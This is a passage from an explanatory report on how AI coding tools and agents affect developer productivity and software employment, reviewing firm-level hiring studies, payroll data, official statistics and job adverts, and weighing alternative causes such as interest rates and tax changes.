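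In this model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent, because nearly all of the gain is lost in the first few steps. Interactive agents, however, raised releases by 20 percent. The model also underpredicted their effect on files, commits and pull requests by roughly two-thirds. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help at later stages. They warn that the model is highly simplified, and it assumes that developers put no more effort into the later stages than before. If developers used the time they saved on coding to prepare releases, releases could grow without AI's help at those stages.

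The evidence is more direct for autonomous agents, which take over part of the work of delivery by preparing pull requests themselves. They increased pull requests by 72 percent but commits by only 34 percent, which can't happen if they only speed up coding. People still had to review and merge the results.

The most common specific request in the SWE-chat logs was for help understanding existing code, at 18 percent of prompts, compared with 12 percent for writing new code. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the April version of this finding as evidence that professional use of agents differs from letting an agent do everything. The finding also counts against their argument, because they list understanding among the bottlenecks, and these developers were using agents to get through it faster. Giray and colleagues' respondents reported testing and checking as their second most common use, after writing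 code.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without human help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise could come from choosing tasks that suit the agents better. But people also tend to try harder tasks as a tool improves, which would hide some of its progress.

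At OpenAI, at least, the three-layer model doesn't separate the tasks agents can do from those they can't. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code to run finished models. Monitoring a live system belongs to the delivery layer, which should resist automation, while writing code belongs to the execution layer, which AI has supposedly compressed already.

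*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some OpenAI teams have ended the office hours at which colleagues brought them technical problems, because agents now do much of that troubleshooting. But in the company's September figures, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI sells these agents, and its researchers have more computing power and fewer old systems to maintain than most software teams, so other employers may be well behind.

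Demirer gives a reason to expect the outer layers to shrink. He told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks are technical, mechanical tasks that people do because AI is bad at them. If he is right, AI's limitations protect at least some of the work in these layers, and better models will remove that protection. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, say that AI's limitations are not what protects these layers.

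### What would refute the model

Narayanan and Kapoor already assume that agents will write nearly all code, so a rising share of AI-written code would not count against their argument. Amdahl's law provides a better test. If coding takes 26 percent of the time, no improvement in coding alone can raise output by more than 35 percent. Even at the highest published share, 61 percent, the limit is 156 percent. If a team sustained an increase larger than that with the same number of people, hours and quality, AI would have to be saving time on deciding or delivering as well. A company that measured how its own engineers spend their time could set a much tighter limit. It would need to measure output by the finished features that customers use, because a team can raise the number of releases by making each one smaller.

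Time records would test the model more directly. The model predicts that as agents improve, people will still spend about the same number of hours specifying and checking each feature. If those hours fell by half without faults in live systems becoming more common, the outer layers would be shrinking.

The claim about accountability needs evidence from places where mistakes do serious harm, such as banks and hospitals. If they began letting agents' changes go live without an engineer's review and their losses did not grow, that would show human review had been needed only because AI was unreliable. If they kept the reviews long after agents had become more reliable than the reviewers, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about the strength of law and norms.

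Their claim that people will always move up to harder decisions is the hardest to test, because whenever AI takes over a kind of decision, the claim's defenders can say that the human part has moved elsewhere. It can be tested only as a claim about amounts, for example that products of similar complexity will need as many hours of human decision-making in 2028 as they do now.

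## Hiring at firms that adopt AI tools

Economists study how AI tools affect employment by comparing hiring at firms that adopt them with hiring at firms that don't. Firms, like individual programmers, choose whether to adopt the tools, and early adopters tend to differ from other firms in ways that also affect how many people they hire.

### Why adopters are hard to compare with other firms

The standard method for such comparisons is difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm that adopts AI goes from 100 hires a year to 80, while a similar firm without AI goes from 100 to 90. Because hiring fell by 10 at the firm without AI, the method attributes only the other 10 lost hires at the first firm to AI. This works if hiring at both firms would have changed by the same amount without AI, an assumption known as parallel trends.

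*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, by Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research, shows that companies that adopt an AI tool can differ sharply from other companies before they adopt it. It covers 5,414 large companies that already stored their code on GitHub, 62 percent of which had bought GitHub's assistant Copilot by mid-2025. Before Copilot went on sale to such companies in January 2023, the future adopters hired the equivalent of 2.8 percent of their workforce each month, compared with 2.15 percent at the others. The future adopters also had about two and a half times as many employees on average, and their software engineering staff had grown by 15.6 percent in a year, compared with 9.6 percent. Their hiring surged in 2021 and then dropped steeply during 2022, before they could buy Copilot.

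A simple before-and-after comparison of adopters with other firms therefore gives contradictory results. Relative to firms that never bought Copilot, adopters' technical hiring fell by about 10 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but their technical headcount rose by about 7 percent. Both figures mostly reflect the earlier boom, because adopters' hiring had further to fall and the people they hired during the boom were still on the payroll.

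### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon used the timing of GitHub's scheduled contract reviews, which led some firms to adopt Copilot sooner than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. At these reviews, usually about a year apart, large customers meet GitHub's sales staff to change the number of licences and consider new products. A firm that wants to buy at any other time has to make a separate business case and wait for its lawyers, security staff and budget holders to approve it. Even before Copilot existed, the share of firms adding ordinary GitHub licences rose from roughly 10 to 40 percent in the two months around a review.

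GitHub had set each firm's next review date by December 2022, a month before the launch, so whether a firm's review fell in March or October was nearly random with respect to AI. Firms with early reviews tended to be larger, because sales staff had originally pursued the biggest accounts at the start of the year. Otherwise the early and late groups looked similar, and allowing firms of different sizes to follow different trends barely changed the results.

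The researchers compared firms that had already been reviewed with firms still awaiting review. A firm reviewed in March 2023 is in the comparison group until that month and in the reviewed group afterwards. They tracked hiring from January 2021 to June 2025 using data from Revelio Labs, which builds workforce records largely from LinkedIn profiles. The sample covers about 38 percent of US workers in programming and related computing jobs. They classed eight roles as "technical", from software engineers to cybersecurity specialists and hardware designers.

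### How a 7.6 percent fall becomes 29 percent

Twelve months after the review, reviewed firms were hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers per month than they would have if they had followed the path of firms still waiting for theirs. The review raised the share of firms that had bought Copilot by about 20 percentage points. The other reviewed firms either would have bought it by then anyway or still had not. If reviews affect hiring only by getting firms to buy Copilot, the fifth of firms that bought it because of the review accounts for the entire average fall, and hiring at those firms must have fallen by much more than 7.6 percent.

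Dividing 7.6 by 0.20 gives 38 percent, which is not the published figure. Percentage falls don't add up that way: five successive falls of 7.6 percent come to 33 percent. Raymond and Dillon therefore divide changes in the natural logarithm of hiring and convert the answer back to a percentage at the end. They also report the 7.6 percent from monthly data and the 29 percent from quarterly data, which have slightly different inputs:

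| | Monthly data | Quarterly data |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log hiring, all reviewed firms | −0.079 | −0.073 |
| The same change as a percentage | −7.6% | −7.0% |
| Extra share of firms adopting because of the review | 0.193 | 0.215 |
| Log change divided by extra share | −0.409 | −0.340 |
| Change in hiring at firms induced to adopt | −34% | −29% |

Technical hiring fell from about 55 to about 51 hires per quarter at the average reviewed firm, and to about 39 at a firm that adopted AI tools because of its review.

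These estimates are much less certain than they look. The monthly fall of 7.6 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 14 percent, so it only just excludes zero. The interval for the 29 percent estimate runs from a fall of 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent. The study is reasonable evidence that Copilot reduced technical hiring at these firms, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

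Hiring started to slow about five months after the review. A year after the review, firms also had about 14 percent fewer technical vacancies, although that estimate is imprecise too. The vacancies stayed open for about as long as before, which suggests that firms were looking for fewer people rather than struggling to find them.

Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in total technical headcount after a year, but a change would have been hard to detect. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6 percent cut in hiring comes to about 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2 percent of the technical staff. The estimated fall in headcount was 1.6 percent, which is close to that but too small to distinguish from zero.

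Separations, meaning resignations and dismissals together, did not clearly rise. Across all reviewed firms, the data rule out an increase of more than about 12 percent. For the firms induced to adopt, the interval is much wider, from 28 percent fewer separations to 89 percent more. The data for adopters therefore don't rule out a sizeable rise in departures, although the finding that employers adjusted by hiring less rather than by dismissing people is plausible, since leaving posts empty is cheaper.

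### Which hires disappeared

The study's clearest pattern is in who the firms stopped hiring. To measure how much coding each role involved, the researchers had an AI model read LinkedIn job descriptions for positions that began before Copilot's launch. Coding made up 47 percent of the described duties for software engineers, 36 percent for application developers, 33 percent for data engineers and 22 percent for quality-assurance engineers. It was less important in infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineering.

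Hiring fell among juniors in coding-heavy roles, but it did not fall noticeably more in coding-heavy roles as a whole than in other roles, or among juniors as a whole than among experienced workers. The estimates for junior hiring were negative in all four coding-heavy roles and positive in all four others, and the difference between the two groups is statistically strong. Among firms induced to adopt AI tools, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, with an interval from a fall of 72 percent to a rise of 1 percent. For experienced software engineers, the estimate was a fall of 15 percent, with an interval wide enough to include a large change in either direction.

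Raymond and Dillon used their estimates to work out how adoption would change the mix of hires:

| | Before Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Coding-heavy roles as a share of junior technical hires | 72% | 52% |
| Coding-heavy roles as a share of experienced technical hires | 69% | 74% |
| Juniors as a share of hires in coding-heavy roles | 57% | 45% |
| Juniors as a share of hires in other technical roles | 54% | 68% |

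Part of the drop from 72 to 52 percent comes from an estimated increase in junior hiring in the other roles. Some young people who would have become software engineers may therefore have found work running systems or networks, though the study doesn't track individual applicants.

"Junior" here covers interns, trainees and early-career staff, as Revelio classifies them. The average junior software engineer had finished a bachelor's degree 4.8 years before starting the job, so the 40 percent figure is not an estimate for new graduates.

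Larger productivity gains for juniors, like those in the Copilot trials, need not mean more jobs for them, especially if work also shifts to seniors. The number of workers a firm needs in a group is:

L = m × T / a

T is the total amount of software work the firm does, m is the group's share of that work, and a is the amount each person in the group completes. The earlier formula A^(e−1) is the special case in which m stays fixed, a rises by the factor A and T grows by A^e. Suppose a firm takes on 10 percent more work, juniors become 20 percent more productive, and the juniors' share of the work falls by a fifth because seniors now use Copilot to do some of it. The firm then needs 0.8 × 1.1 / 1.2, or about 0.73, times as many juniors as before. If the juniors' share had not changed, it would need about 0.92 times as many.

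Growth in T affects juniors and seniors at the same firm equally, so it can't explain why their hiring diverged. Either juniors' productivity rose more than seniors' did, or work moved away from juniors. Raymond and Dillon can't separate these causes, but they suggest that juniors' coding tasks are easier to automate because they are self-contained, while seniors' coding is hard to separate from designing systems and taking responsibility for the result. Managers may also have cut hiring because they expected more from AI than it had yet delivered.

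Firms became choosier when hiring experienced software engineers. In the third and fourth quarters after the review, new experienced hires were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's or doctoral degree and had about 1.3 more years of experience, counted from their bachelor's degree. External hiring of experienced engineers fell by 13 percent, while the number of these jobs filled internally did not clearly change. The rise in experience looks too large to take literally. If it came entirely from the fifth of firms that adopted AI tools because of the review, experienced hires at those firms would have needed more than six extra years of experience, compared with an earlier average of 8.7 years. The records also lack a degree date for about half of all positions.

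AI tools could make engineers in cheaper countries more attractive, because they help people work across languages and unfamiliar code. The study found no sign of hiring shifting to India, the most common offshore location. Hiring there fell by an estimated 6 percent after the review, compared with 3 percent in firms' home countries. But the estimate for India is compatible with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of a third, so the study could have missed a shift.

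### Other explanations for the fall in hiring

Contract reviews might coincide with annual budgeting, when firms reset their hiring targets. To check this, Raymond and Dillon moved each firm's review date back by a year, to before Copilot's launch, and looked for a similar fall in hiring. They found no statistically clear effect. The test is limited because it follows firms for only two quarters after the review, and most of the fall after the real reviews came later. At two quarters, the estimated fall was 3 percent for the earlier dates and 5 percent for the real ones, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The check is more convincing for junior software engineers, whose hiring hardly changed after the earlier dates.

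Hiring of accountants did not fall after the real reviews, which is evidence against a general hiring freeze across office jobs. The contrast between coding-heavy and other junior roles is even harder to explain by budget cuts, since a cut to the whole technology department would probably have affected junior systems engineers too.

The results come from established companies, with an average age of 47 years and more than 8,000 employees. Young firms might respond to cheaper software by building more of it and hiring. The data also cover an early period, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions in a chat window. The business versions of the agents Claude Code and Cursor arrived after the data end. Agents could replace more junior work, or some senior work, but this study does not estimate either effect.

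Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. It isn't obvious which result would suit the company, since products that save labour appeal to buyers but are unpopular with the public if they shut out young workers.

Technical hiring at the sampled firms fell by 29 percent between 2022 and 2024, which by coincidence matches the estimated effect of adoption. Raymond and Dillon attribute 10 percent of the fall to Copilot if they apply the average effect of a review to every firm, 19 percent if they count only firms induced to adopt, and 51 percent if they assume that all adopters cut hiring as sharply as those firms did. The last assumption is strong, because firms eager to buy Copilot may have used it differently. Even on that assumption, about half of the fall had other causes, such as higher interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic, changes in tax rules or other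 uses of AI.

### Firms that advertise for AI specialists

A much larger study finds a similar pattern for junior jobs in general. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used Revelio's records of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They had no records of AI purchases, so they counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7 percent of firms but about 16 percent of employment.

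In the May 2026 version of the paper, junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015. Most of the junior decline came from slower hiring, and juniors at adopters became less likely to leave. In occupations highly exposed to AI, junior employment fell by roughly 7 percent relative to the least exposed occupations.

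The adverts also give evidence on m, the share of work that goes to juniors. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' adverts for junior posts, but not in their adverts for senior posts. Tasks typical of senior jobs did not replace them in the junior adverts.

The weak point is selection, since a firm that advertises for AI specialists has probably been expanding its technology work and may have over-hired in 2021, like Raymond and Dillon's adopters. However, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. The decline also remains when they compare juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes any shock that affects both equally, and when they allow each industry its own trend for juniors. They found no evidence that interest-rate changes hit juniors at adopting firms harder.

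These checks rule out many alternative explanations, but not a hiring freeze that was stricter at adopters than at their competitors. A freeze shrinks the junior workforce faster than the senior one even if AI has no effect, because firms fill junior posts mainly from outside, while promotions keep moving junior staff into senior ones.

The timing also casts doubt on automation as the cause, because the decline began in early 2023, when few firms had had time to automate anything. Measuring instead from each firm's first advert, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment started to fall about two quarters later and was down 8 percent after eight quarters. They suggest that firms cut junior hiring because they expected AI to take over the work. If those expectations were too high, some of the jobs may come back.

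### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses better records, from Denmark, and reaches a different result. Statistics Denmark surveyed workers for the study in eleven occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the main survey in late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of everyone's jobs, hours and pay up to December 2024.

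The study compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, about 43 percent of the total, with those that did not. Total hours worked changed in the same way in both groups, and the data rule out a difference of more than 2 percent. The study found no effect on users' earnings either. Employment of young people did fall in several of the occupations studied, including software development, but no faster where employers encouraged chatbots. The content of jobs did change. Around 17 percent of users at workplaces with some AI initiative had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere.

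Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that adoption explains at most a small part of the decline in early-career jobs, though their bounds allow for nearly a quarter of it. The early-career share of employment fell by around 0.6 percentage points, from about 8 percent. Encouragement could have lowered the share by up to a third of a point at 43 percent of workplaces, or 0.14 points overall.

The study has bigger limitations as evidence about programmers. Its tight bounds apply to all eleven occupations together, and the estimates for software developers alone have wide margins of error. Even where employers offered no encouragement, training or tools of their own, 41 percent of staff had tried chatbots at work, compared with 76 percent where employers only encouraged their use. The study therefore compares more use with less, and daily use was uncommon in both groups.

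### Why the three results differ

The studies measured different things, as the table shows:

| | Raymond and Dillon | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as adopting | Buying Copilot | Advertising for staff to build AI into the firm's work | Encouraging staff to use chatbots |
| Compared with | Firms awaiting a contract review | Firms that placed no such advert | Workplaces without encouragement |
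| Workers covered | Technical staff at large firms | Junior and senior staff in all occupations | Eleven occupations in Denmark |
| Data end | June 2025 | Early 2025 | December 2024 |
| Main result | Fewer junior hires in coding-heavy roles | Junior employment down about 9% | No detectable effect on jobs |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. The Danish study rules out a change in total hours of more than 2 percent, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical headcount fell by 1.6 percent, so the two are compatible on total employment. Humlum and Vestergaard also measured how often jobs appeared and disappeared, and could rule out effects larger than 0.5 percent of employment per month. A 29 percent cut in hiring at the average firm in the Copilot study would come to about 0.6 percent of technical staff per month. The Danish study would probably have detected an effect that large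 across all eleven occupations, but the average could easily have hidden one confined to junior coders.

The kind of adoption also matters. An employer that pays for a coding assistant for most of its engineers, or recruits people to install AI, is more committed than one that encourages teachers and clerks to try a chatbot. Timing may also explain part of the gap, since hiring in the Copilot study took most of a year to respond and the Danish records stop six months earlier.

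Firms that adopt AI may still differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring, which makes the Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate the hardest to interpret as an effect of AI. The Copilot study addresses this problem best but has the widest margins of error. Its finding about junior coders still deserves the most weight for software engineering because it is based on actual purchases, timing that firms did not choose for this purpose, and a difference between roles that a general slump would not produce.

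All three designs measure how adopters differ from other firms, so they miss any change common to both, a problem economists call the missing intercept. If executives everywhere stopped recruiting juniors because they expected AI to do the work, hiring would fall equally at adopters and non-adopters, and the estimated effect would be zero. Adopters may also use AI to take customers from competitors, which then cut jobs that these comparisons would not attribute to AI. The designs can also overstate job losses across the profession, because juniors whom adopters turn away may find work at other firms.

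## Payrolls, official statistics and job adverts

Payroll records, official surveys and job adverts cover much more of the labour market than comparisons between firms, so they can show changes common to firms that have adopted AI and firms that haven't. But they also reflect everything else that affected employment after 2022, so researchers have to separate AI's effect from the rest.

### Where the 19 percent gap comes from

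*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payrolls of many US employers. The August 2026 revision follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using ratings made with GPT-4 of how far language models could automate each occupation's tasks. Software developers, accountants and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and cleaners and construction labourers are in the least exposed.

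They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The picture for workers aged 22 to 25 is different:

| Occupations | Share of 22-to-25-year-olds' jobs, November 2022 | Change in their employment by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 57% | −11% |
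| Three least exposed fifths | 43% | +10% |
| All | 100% | −2% |

For every 100 young people employed in the more exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If their employment had grown as fast as that of young people in the less exposed occupations, there would have been 110, so the actual number was 19 percent below that benchmark. More experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent.

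The 19 percent figure depends partly on growth in the less exposed occupations, so it is not a count of lost jobs. A young person who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. Suppose 100 young workers are divided as in the table, with 57 in exposed occupations and 43 in less exposed ones. If five of the 57 moved to less exposed work, employment would fall by 9 percent in the first group and rise by 12 percent in the second. That would produce a gap of 18 percent without reducing the number of young people in work. There is little sign of a large shift of this kind, because less exposed occupations grew by between 5 and 16 percent in every age group, with no clear pattern by age.

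The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Departures from those occupations fell at least as much as elsewhere. This fits the firm-level studies, in which employers adjusted mainly by hiring less.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of conversations with its Claude models to separate uses that substitute for workers from uses that complement them. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew more slowly in occupations where people mostly delegated tasks to Claude, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of this measure. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment and a small positive relationship with that of workers over 40. The distinction is less clear for programmers, because Anthropic's classification counts pasting in a script and asking Claude to fix an error as automation, even though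 a programmer who does this is still directing the work step by step.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a software engineer's pay. Young developers' base pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' for a time, perhaps because firms had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

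### Software developers by age

The 19 percent figure covers all of the more exposed occupations, including software development. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the results, so the pattern extends well beyond software.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the ADP figures every month, reported in July 2026 that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was more than 20 percent below its November 2022 level. Over the same period, employment had fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown at older ages, rising by more than 20 percent among developers aged 41 to 49. A total for all developers would hide most of this, because people aged 22 to 25 hold only about 7 percent of all jobs in the ADP sample.

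### Why the headline figure changed

Earlier versions of the ADP study reported a headline fall of 13 percent, using data to July 2025, and then 16 percent, using data to September 2025. Both figures came from comparing more and less exposed occupations inside the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of firm-wide changes, such as a collapse in sales. The 19 percent figure does not include this adjustment, so the three figures do not form a single series. The unadjusted gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next eleven months.

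Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the simple ratio because it requires no modelling choices. The within-firm estimates had also become less stable. ADP has no job title for about 30 percent of workers, and the researchers changed how they fill these gaps and how they match occupations to exposure scores. With the August 2025 sample rules applied to the new data, the within-firm fall in the most exposed fifth is only about 5 percent and not statistically significant. In the next fifth it is about 12 percent and still significant. Looser rules that admit smaller firms give falls of about 7 and 11 percent in the same two groups, both significant.

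The within-firm evidence therefore still suggests a decline, but it is smaller than the headline figure and is not largest where exposure is highest. These estimates could understate AI's effect, because the adjustment also removes any reduction in employment that AI causes throughout a firm. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported that the within-firm decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and attributed the earlier falls at least partly to causes other than AI.

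### How well the payroll result holds up

Employment in exposed occupations was already diverging from employment in others before ChatGPT. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when lockdowns hit physical and face-to-face work harder. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had roughly reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022. The remaining 17 or so points came afterwards, and a return to pre-pandemic levels would not explain them.

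Adjusting for education weakens the result more than adjusting for any other factor the researchers tested. Before adjustment, employment growth among young workers was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points. In a larger sample of firms with a shorter history, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as what they missed at school and university during the pandemic. AI may also be best at what formal education teaches, in which case adjusting for education would hide part of its effect. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce with more than 35 percent graduates, so the data can't separate these two explanations cleanly.

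The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large official household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero, compared with 13 in the ADP data. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters less for software than for other work, because the two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. Even there, the survey's margin of error is wide, from 7 to 35 points.

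ADP's customers are not typical either. The sample has too many large firms and very few with under ten employees. It also leaves out newer start-ups, because each firm must have been in the data since January 2021, so the study would miss any young programmers who have gone to work for them. Results were similar when firms could enter and leave the sample, but this only partly answers the objection, since new businesses may not use ADP at all.

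*Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, also found a link between AI exposure and falling employment, but only among younger workers. Atkinson and Yamco infer that AI has raised overall unemployment only slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the changes they observed.

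### How many coders there would have been

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, examine how the number of coders of all ages changed. They use the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, and define coders as people in ten occupations for which programming is an important skill. Software developers are the largest group, and the others include programmers, web developers, database administrators and some scientists. Coders hold about 3.7 percent of US jobs.

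The number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT's release and has grown by about 1 percent a year since. Part of the slowdown could be due to the industries they work in. About 40 percent of coders work for firms that design software and computer systems for clients.

To allow for this, Crane and Soto built a counterfactual in which coders keep a constant share of the jobs in each industry. Its growth rate is:

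z = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here s is the share of all coders who worked in an industry the month before, and g is the growth of that industry's employment, excluding coders. Suppose 40 percent of coders work for software contractors and 60 percent for banks. If other employment grows by 5 percent at the contractors and 1 percent at the banks, coder employment should grow by 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1, or 2.6 percent. If it grows by only 0.6 percent, the 2-point shortfall reflects something specific to coders.

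Before November 2022, coders were already falling behind this benchmark by about 1 percentage point a year. After that, they fell behind by a further 3.2 points a year (standard error 0.6). The shortfall was similar in industries that employ many coders and those that employ few. Crane and Soto found no consistent change of this kind in the occupations least exposed to AI.

Three years of growth 3 percentage points a year below the benchmark amounts to about 500,000 fewer jobs than expected, on a base of roughly 5.8 million. Crane and Soto warn against saying that AI eliminated half a million jobs. Many of those affected will have found other work, perhaps in occupations that now involve some coding, and the calculation ignores any jobs that AI creates elsewhere by making firms more productive.

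The method assumes that an ordinary boom or slump changes all jobs in an industry by the same proportion. This is doubtful for software, because a company short of money can postpone new products and stop hiring developers while keeping the accountants and support staff that its existing products need. The counterfactual would then make an ordinary slump look like a shock specific to coders. Conversely, if AI also reduces a software company's need for support staff, the benchmark falls and the shortfall in developer jobs looks too small.

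The timing is also imprecise. The gap widened noticeably only in mid-2024, which is consistent with a gradual response to better tools. But a statistical test for sudden changes found one in June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Crane and Soto suspect that the test did not separate the end of the pandemic from the arrival of AI. When they widened or narrowed their definition of coders by a quarter, most estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance.

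The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections imply that the slower growth in employment will last. They show the number of software developers and testers growing by about 1 percent a year, which matches the recent rate for Crane and Soto's broader group and is about a fifth of that group's rate before ChatGPT.

### What job adverts show

Job adverts respond faster than employment because an employer can withdraw a vacancy in a day. Crane and Soto report that software listings on the job site Indeed fell by more than half during 2022 and 2023, then stayed mostly flat. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), which relays figures from Indeed and the broadcaster CNBC, reported in October that US software listings had risen almost 15 percent since late February 2025, while listings of all kinds had fallen 7 percent. Software listings were still about 27.5 percent below their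 pre-pandemic level.

Senior posts accounted for 71 percent of the growth in software listings between May 2025 and May 2026, and posts with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent, with some overlap between the two. The first figure fits the payroll data, but it shows a shift towards senior posts only if they made up less than 71 percent of listings in May 2025.

The recovery has stalled at technology companies. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) covers vacancies at more than 9,000 of these companies worldwide. Open engineering roles grew by 29 percent during 2024 and 15 percent during 2025, but by only 2.5 percent in the year to November 2026, when there were fewer than in March. Indeed's figures cover US employers of every kind and start from an earlier date, so both sources can be right. Banks, hospitals and manufacturers may now be hiring developers faster than technology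 companies are.

Job adverts are a poor guide to how many people employers hire. Rachitsky also reports that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the twelve months to April 2026, less than half the peak of 239,000 in 2022, and that the number has fallen every year since. From January 2024, engineering vacancies rose 44 percent while hiring fell 17 percent. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find, but the gap could have other causes. The vacancy figures are worldwide, while the hiring figures cover only the US. A post that stays open for six months also appears in every monthly count but produces one hire at most. Generative AI makes adverts easier to write, so employers may post more jobs that they have little intention of filling. The hiring figures deserve more weight in measuring displacement.

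Vacancies for product managers, who decide what a software product should do, have grown by 56 percent since the start of 2023, compared with 43 percent for engineering. Product managers' share of hiring in the five main product roles also rose, from 16 percent in 2021 to 21 percent. This is roughly what we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's three-layer model if AI made code easier to write and left decisions to people. It's less reassuring for engineers, because it suggests that employers may give some of those decisions to others.

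The work advertised can change even when the number of adverts stays the same. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed a sample of 9.4 million US adverts from all sectors, posted between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to judge how many of the tasks in each advert AI could speed up substantially. The average for these tasks fell from the third quarter of 2023. About 52 percent of the fall came from employers advertising different jobs, and 39 percent from different tasks in adverts for the same kinds of jobs. Both changes mattered in junior adverts. A junior developer post advertised today may therefore involve different work from one advertised in 2021.

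### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates discourage investment that takes years to pay off, including much investment in software.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at 18 percentage points for young workers. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and started to fall.

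The test is weaker for software. The sensitivity estimates predate 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and do not separate young workers from older ones. They also may not capture the effect on start-ups when investors stop funding unprofitable companies. Interest rates could therefore explain a good part of the fall in software hiring in 2022 and 2023, but they are a much less convincing explanation for why the gap between young and older workers was still growing in 2026.

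### Taxes on software development

Until 2022, a US company could deduct the full cost of developing software, including developers' salaries, from its taxable income in the year it spent the money. A tax law passed in 2017 made companies spread the deduction for domestic research and development, including software, over five years, starting in 2022. A company that earned $10 million and spent all of it on developers could then owe tax despite having made no profit. This gave companies a reason to employ fewer developers shortly before ChatGPT was released.

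Studies of the tax change disagree. One of the two that Crane and Soto cited found that companies cut research spending, while the other, which covered a broader sample and a longer period, found no fall in research done in-house. Crane and Soto found that coders also fell behind the benchmark in industries that employ few of them, where the tax change should have mattered less. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025. If the tax change had been the main cause, young developers' prospects should have improved soon afterwards, but the payroll figures show no such recovery.

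Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that taxes can't explain their result because it holds when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They use the same test to argue against pandemic over-hiring as an explanation. This is a good defence of their claim about exposed occupations in general, but the test excludes developers, so it can't rule out either explanation for them.

### Offshoring and remote work

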